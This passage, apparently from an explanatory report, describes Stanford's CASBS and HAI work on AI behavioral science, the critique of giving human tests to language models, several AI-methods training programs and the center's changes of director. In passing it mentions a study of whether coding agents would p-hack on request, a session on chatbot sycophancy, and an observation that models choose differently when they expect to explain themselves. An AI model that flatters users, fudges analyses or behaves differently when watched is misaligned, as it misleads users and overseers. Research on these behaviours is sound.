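The third area covers what happens once people and AI systems share workplaces, schools and markets. Jackson and colleagues argue that studying each system alone can miss important effects. A person may get information from one AI and share it on a platform that another AI runs, where other systems collect it as data. Each designer may do a good job and still cause problems for the others.

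In a study of hiring, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li looked at 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled it more often made worse hires on average. A good algorithm therefore isn't enough if people ignore it, though people can also trust an algorithm too much. The test was much simpler than a modern chatbot, so the study is better evidence about managers than about today's AI.

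The agenda also covers the economy as a whole, citing a study of Chile in which at least 80% of workers had jobs where generative AI could speed up at least 30% of their tasks. This measures how much work AI could affect, not how many jobs it will eliminate. Even if machines become better than people at everything, people will keep some work as long as the machines aren't free, because it will pay to use each where it has the greatest relative advantage. The agenda suggests, for example, that nurse practitioners' jobs may be safer than those of doctors who mainly diagnose and prescribe, since much of a nurse practitioner's work requires dexterity.

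The paper acknowledges that predicting technology accurately over decades may be impossible. In one model it cites, AI adds less than one percentage point to economic growth over ten years, while models based on the assumption that AI will speed up science itself predict a much larger transformation. The paper recommends planning for several scenarios and revising the plans as evidence comes in.

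### Do tests made for people work on AI?

The agenda's most contested assumption is that methods developed for people will also work on machines. In *Position* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop new tests for it. They compare using human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The paper first appeared a month before the agenda, so it isn't a reply, but it cites the 2024 study by Jackson's team among those that gave personality questionnaires to language models. They revised the paper in May 2026.

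Their objection concerns how psychologists build a test. In a simple version, the answer to one question is X = α + λξ + ε, where α is the question's baseline, ξ is the trait, such as extraversion, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from many people's answers. To compare two groups, they need "measurement invariance," which means that members of both groups with the same level of the trait show the same pattern of answers. Otherwise, the same score can mean different things in each group. Researchers can't assume that people and language models meet this condition.

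Questionnaires can also make a model look human by accident. Suppose one question is about being talkative and another is about being quiet, with the second scored in reverse. A model that answers 5 out of 5 to both gets a 5 and a 1, for an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that agrees with everything can look like an ordinary person. Sühr found this kind of pattern in real models in 2023.

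More recent studies also support the critique. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues, in which subtle changes in the meaning of test questions led to significantly different responses from people and models. In 2026, Jung and colleagues found that tests of sexism, racism and morality did not carry over to language models, because the scores did not match how the models behaved in related tasks.

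These results are more damaging to personality questionnaires than to games. A model's choice to give away $50 of an imaginary $100 is a fact about its behavior, whether or not it has anything like a personality. Researchers can repeat the game, compare models under the same conditions and find out which instructions change the result. Sühr and colleagues also see this freedom to experiment as an advantage of studying machines. Calling the model "altruistic" and expecting it to be generous elsewhere is harder to justify, because the model gave up nothing by splitting hypothetical money and its training data may have included many descriptions of the dictator game.

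The "as if" argument avoids the question of whether a model has humanlike traits, but it still depends on the model behaving consistently across situations. Jackson observed that a model chooses differently when it expects to explain itself, which is a reason to doubt that consistency. It is also unclear what a test result describes. Jackson compared a model in a single session to one human subject, but a different instruction at the start can make the same model act like a banker or a generous person. Sühr and colleagues say researchers need to decide whether to treat a model as an individual or a population before they choose a test. A good trial of the agenda's approach would be to infer a model's apparent goal from a few games, predict its choices in a very different task, and see whether the prediction holds when the instructions change.

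## Training, fellowships and changes of director, 2025 to 2026

In July 2026, CASBS started a one-week course, the Summer Institute in AI Methods for Social Scientists (AIMS), which taught some of the methods that Jackson and his colleagues had described in their agenda for AI behavioral science. CASBS organized the course without visible help from HAI. It also changed directors twice that summer. One of the directors, Cuéllar, was a senior fellow at HAI, but he left within six weeks for the AI company Anthropic.

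### A week of AI methods

AIMS ran from July 26 to 31. Noshir Contractor, a professor of behavioral sciences at Northwestern University and a 2025–26 CASBS fellow, organized it with Lara Tiedens, a social psychologist who was then the interim director of CASBS. According to CASBS's *Call for Applications 2026*, the organizers wanted social scientists who were new to AI methods and had a research project to try them on. Applicants didn't need programming experience. They gave preference to postdocs and to professors without tenure, though strong senior graduate students could also apply. CASBS paid for lodging and meals. It asked participants to cover travel from their research funds, but said it might be able to help those who couldn't.

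The call listed nine instructors. Jackson, Willer and Amir Goldberg came from Stanford, and Contractor, Dashun Wang and Yingdan Lu from Northwestern. The others were Sameer Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, Angela Aristidou of University College London, and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, the only one from a company. The curriculum covered five uses of AI:

- Helping with every stage of research, from reviewing the literature to writing up the findings.
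- Analyzing language and other symbolic data. One technique, word embeddings, turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses end up close together. By comparing texts from different decades, a researcher can see how a word's associations have changed.
- Analyzing data that goes beyond language. A researcher might use video of meetings, for example, to study how people's gestures change when their boss walks in.
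- Having AI interact with people in a study. A chatbot or virtual character can take part in thousands of conversations that would be hard to stage with actors.
- Replacing people with simulations. A researcher could build "digital twins" of real people and use them to estimate how a population would respond to a new policy.

Most of this uses AI as a tool for studying people, which is only one of the three areas in the agenda. The fourth use also partly concerns how people and AI affect each other. The call did not include using behavioral science to evaluate AI, although Jackson may have covered it, since he works on it.

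The last use is the most contested because Gao and colleagues had found a mismatch between simulated and real subjects. Beginners would therefore need to learn both how to build a simulation and when to distrust it.

More than 300 people applied for the 22 places, according to WashU's *Shiran Victoria Shen Selected for the Stanford CASBS Summer Institute*, a notice about a political scientist who got in. The acceptance rate of about 7% shows clear demand for the course, but there is less evidence of what it achieved. Stanford University's *Lara Tiedens appointed as CASBS director* (2026) says the course had "already spurred multiple interdisciplinary projects," but names none of them. The announcement, written to introduce Tiedens as the new permanent director, came out only a month after the course.

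The program's web page, CASBS's *Institute on AI Methods for Social Scientists (AIMS)*, names only Contractor and Tiedens as organizers, and the call does not list HAI as an organizer, sponsor or funder. AIMS was therefore a CASBS program, with a Northwestern professor as its main outside partner.

### Two other Stanford programs

Other parts of Stanford were also teaching social scientists about AI in 2026. On April 17, the Graduate School of Business, the economics department, the Stanford Institute for Research in the Social Sciences and Stanford Impact Labs held a workshop called "Empirical Work in the Age of AI." Neither CASBS nor HAI organized it. HAI's only connection was through two speakers, the economists Susan Athey (an HAI senior fellow) and Matthew Gentzkow (an HAI faculty affiliate).

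The workshop focused on AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Stanford University's *‘The most exciting time to be a social scientist’* recounts how Rose Tan, a Stanford-trained economist at the company Snowflake, began with an empty folder and asked Anthropic's Claude Code to replicate a classic economics paper in front of the audience. The political scientist Yiqing Xu had built a system that verified the numbers in nearly 400 papers. He had once spent four years on a set of 67 papers, and could now check 90 in three days. Andrew Hall, a political economist, had tested whether coding agents would "p-hack" on request, meaning adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant, and found that they mostly refused.

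Most of the speakers expected AI to improve research but also had doubts. Guido Imbens, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked what would happen to peer review if the amount of plausible-looking research grew tenfold. Athey said that a written paragraph used to show that its author had thought hard, but that it no longer did.

Michael Tomz, who directs the Stanford Institute for Research in the Social Sciences, asked whether simulations could one day supplement or replace human subjects. Hall did not believe the startups that already claimed to do this. "My hot take is, it's all wrong," he said, though he wanted to test it. Athey recommended the more modest step of trying out a survey or experiment on simulated data before running it on people. This is easier to defend than the "digital twins" in the AIMS curriculum, because the final results still come from real people.

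The Summer Institute in Computational Social Science at Stanford (SICSS-Stanford) was more like AIMS. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center and Social Media Lab hosted it from August 10 to 21, 2026, and the Oak Foundation partly funded it. Hancock, who had helped lead HAI's 2019 workshop, directs the center. Institutions around the world have held similar institutes since 2018, and this was Stanford's second.

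SICSS-Stanford lasted two weeks and put more emphasis on group projects. Its 23 participants came from 19 institutions and formed seven teams, as Robertson and DeVerna (2026) report in *Two Weeks of Computational Social Science at Stanford*. One team used simulated conversations to test whether a bridge-building voice could soften the effect of polarizing ones. Another studied whether public predictions help bring about the outcomes they forecast. Many teams have continued their projects since the institute ended.

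Unlike the AIMS call, SICSS-Stanford also treated AI as a subject of research. One session was about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. SICSS also promised to release all the teaching materials as open source.

No center helped run more than one of these three programs, and the programs suited different people. The April speakers mostly addressed Stanford's own doctoral students. SICSS-Stanford was for doctoral students and early-career researchers who could spare two weeks for a team project. AIMS was better for a postdoc or junior professor who had their own project and had never written code.

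### Fellowships and shared posts

CASBS and HAI both host fellows and share some with other organizations, but their published lists show no sign of a joint CASBS–HAI fellowship. For 2026–27, CASBS offered partner fellowships with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the National University of Singapore, Linköping University, the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, and Korean and Taiwanese programs. Its announcement of that year's fellows also lists one supported in collaboration with an institute in South Africa, but none with HAI.

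CASBS and HAI have both shared fellows with other parts of Stanford. In 2025–26, CASBS had a fellow in collaboration with the Stanford VMware Women's Leadership Innovation Lab, according to Social Science Space's *CASBS Welcomes 2025-26 Cohort of Fellows* (2025). Stanford HAI (2022) said many of its 2022–23 fellows had joint appointments elsewhere on campus. It named five centers, two departments and the Graduate School of Education, but not CASBS.

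The two programs also tend to look for people at different career stages. All seven of HAI's new fellows in 2022 were finishing a doctorate or had recently completed one. CASBS requires candidates to be at least three to four years past the doctorate and does not offer postdoctoral fellowships, according to its *Fellowship Application Guidelines and Selection Process*. This may explain why the two never set up a joint program, although HAI has some senior fellows too. The lists have gaps between 2019 and 2025, so they don't rule out an isolated joint appointment.

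CASBS fellows have worked on AI without a joint program. One fellow, Elena Esposito, a sociologist at Bielefeld University and the University of Bologna, spent 2025–26 writing a book about algorithmic prediction. The book examines what happens when people combine traditional statistics with machine learning, and how this affects society. Gaetani (2026), introducing an interview with her in *At the Forefront of Prediction Research*, notes that she prefers the term "artificial communication" to "artificial intelligence". On this view, a system matters for its role in communication, and it need not think as a person does.

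In 2021 Esposito won an award from the Falling Walls Foundation for her work on how algorithmic forecasts disrupt "shared uncertainty." People pool their risks in insurance, for example, partly because nobody knows who will have an accident or fall ill. If an algorithm could predict this for each person, people at low risk would have less reason to share the cost. The European Research Council has funded her project on algorithmic prediction at Bielefeld since 2019, so the CASBS fellowship gave her time to write about a subject she was already studying.

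Contractor, Ho and Sethi were in the same class of fellows. Ho is the law professor who had spoken in the 2022 webcast, and Sethi questioned Jackson about AI and human motives on the CASBS podcast. Contractor's fellowship had the clearest effect on the center's AI work, because he helped organize AIMS.

Levi, Markoff and Cuéllar are among the people documented as having held posts at both CASBS and HAI. Not all of them held both posts at the same time. HAI's faculty listing still gives Levi's title as director of CASBS, although she left that post in 2022. Cuéllar had the strongest connection of the three in 2026, since he was about to run CASBS while serving as a senior fellow at HAI.

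### Five directors in four years

Levi directed CASBS for more than eight years. The post has changed hands often since then, as Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) recounts. Walter Powell, a Stanford scholar, filled in after Levi. Sarah Soule then took over, but left in June 2025 to lead Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

| Director | Time in the post | Status |
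|---|---|---|
| Margaret Levi | 2014 to August 2022 | Permanent |
| Walter Powell | 2022 to 2023 | Interim |
| Sarah Soule | September 2023 to June 2025 | Permanent |
| Lara Tiedens | June 2025 to July 2026 | Interim |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | July to August 10, 2026 | Permanent |
| Lara Tiedens | August 2026 | Interim |
| Lara Tiedens | Since September 1, 2026 | Permanent |

Some AI work continued through these changes. The 2025 workshop took place near the end of Soule's term, and Tiedens started AIMS during her first year as interim director. But CASBS had interim directors for about two of the four years after Levi left, and an interim director cannot easily commit the center to a long partnership.

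### Cuéllar's appointment and departure

Stanford announced in January 2026 that Cuéllar would become director of CASBS in July. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution, and had been a justice of the California Supreme Court. He would also return to Stanford Law School and direct Knight-Hennessy Scholars, the university's large graduate fellowship program. The program said he would stay on HAI's advisory council.

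Cuéllar seemed well placed to bring CASBS and HAI closer together. He had chaired the CASBS board for five years and, at the request of California's governor, had served on a working group on advanced AI with Li, HAI's founding co-director, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their 2025 report informed a state law that requires developers of advanced AI to meet safety and transparency standards. Abby Smith Rumsey, the chair of the CASBS board, said in CASBS's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to return to Stanford* that he had "a clear vision" for how social science would engage with AI and bioengineering. Cuéllar spoke more generally about connecting curiosity-driven research to the world's hardest problems. Neither announced a new program with HAI.

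In the same month, Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. The report also mentions his plans to return to Stanford, so both roles were public well before he started at CASBS.

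Cuéllar became director of CASBS in July. AIMS took place later that month, though Tiedens had planned it before Cuéllar arrived. By August 4, it was public that he would leave both CASBS and the Knight-Hennessy Scholars on August 10 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had directed CASBS for six weeks at most. CASBS had expected its 2026–27 fellows to be the first class he led, but he left before they arrived in September.

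At Anthropic, Cuéllar would be in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations. He stepped down from the Trust to take the job and went on leave from the law school. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reported that he would answer to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and that Anthropic's relationship with the US government was badly strained at the time. In Anthropic's statement, Cuéllar said that democracies "must set the terms on which this technology advances" and that no place was more consequential for this work than the company. Anthropic described him as a senior fellow at HAI but did not say whether he would keep that post.

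Rumsey said the change came "as a surprise to all of us," especially after such a short time, but in these remarks she did not object to Cuéllar's choice of employer. She wished him well, called him a close friend of CASBS and said she expected him to keep contributing to it. She said the board and the university's leaders were committed to a smooth transition and had begun looking for a replacement.

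Cuéllar's overlapping roles raise a question about independence. For a few weeks, he directed a center that studies how AI affects people while also helping to oversee an AI company. Defenders of such arrangements usually argue that outside trustees can hold a company to its public mission, and that they need to know the field to do it well. That argument applies to his work on the Trust, but not to his new job, in which he represents the company. He had little time to influence research at CASBS, and the most obvious disadvantage for the center was having to search for a director again.

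The search was short. Tiedens filled in again, as Social Science Space's *Tiedens Takes Permanent Post Directing CASBS* (2026) reports, and on September 1 she became the permanent director. CASBS (2026) gives her term as five years. She was still director in December 2026. Tiedens had been a fellow at the center in 2008–09 and a board member since 2023, and she has recently studied how well AI can diagnose social relationships and group dynamics.

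As interim director, Tiedens had started two programs besides AIMS. One brings in practitioners, who use behavioral science in their work outside universities, to spend time with the regular fellows. The other, CASBS Convenes, adds workshops and conferences at the center, including one in spring 2026 on the risks of relationships with chatbots. Stanford's account of her appointment mentions no post at HAI, so CASBS no longer has the personal link to HAI it briefly had through Cuéllar.
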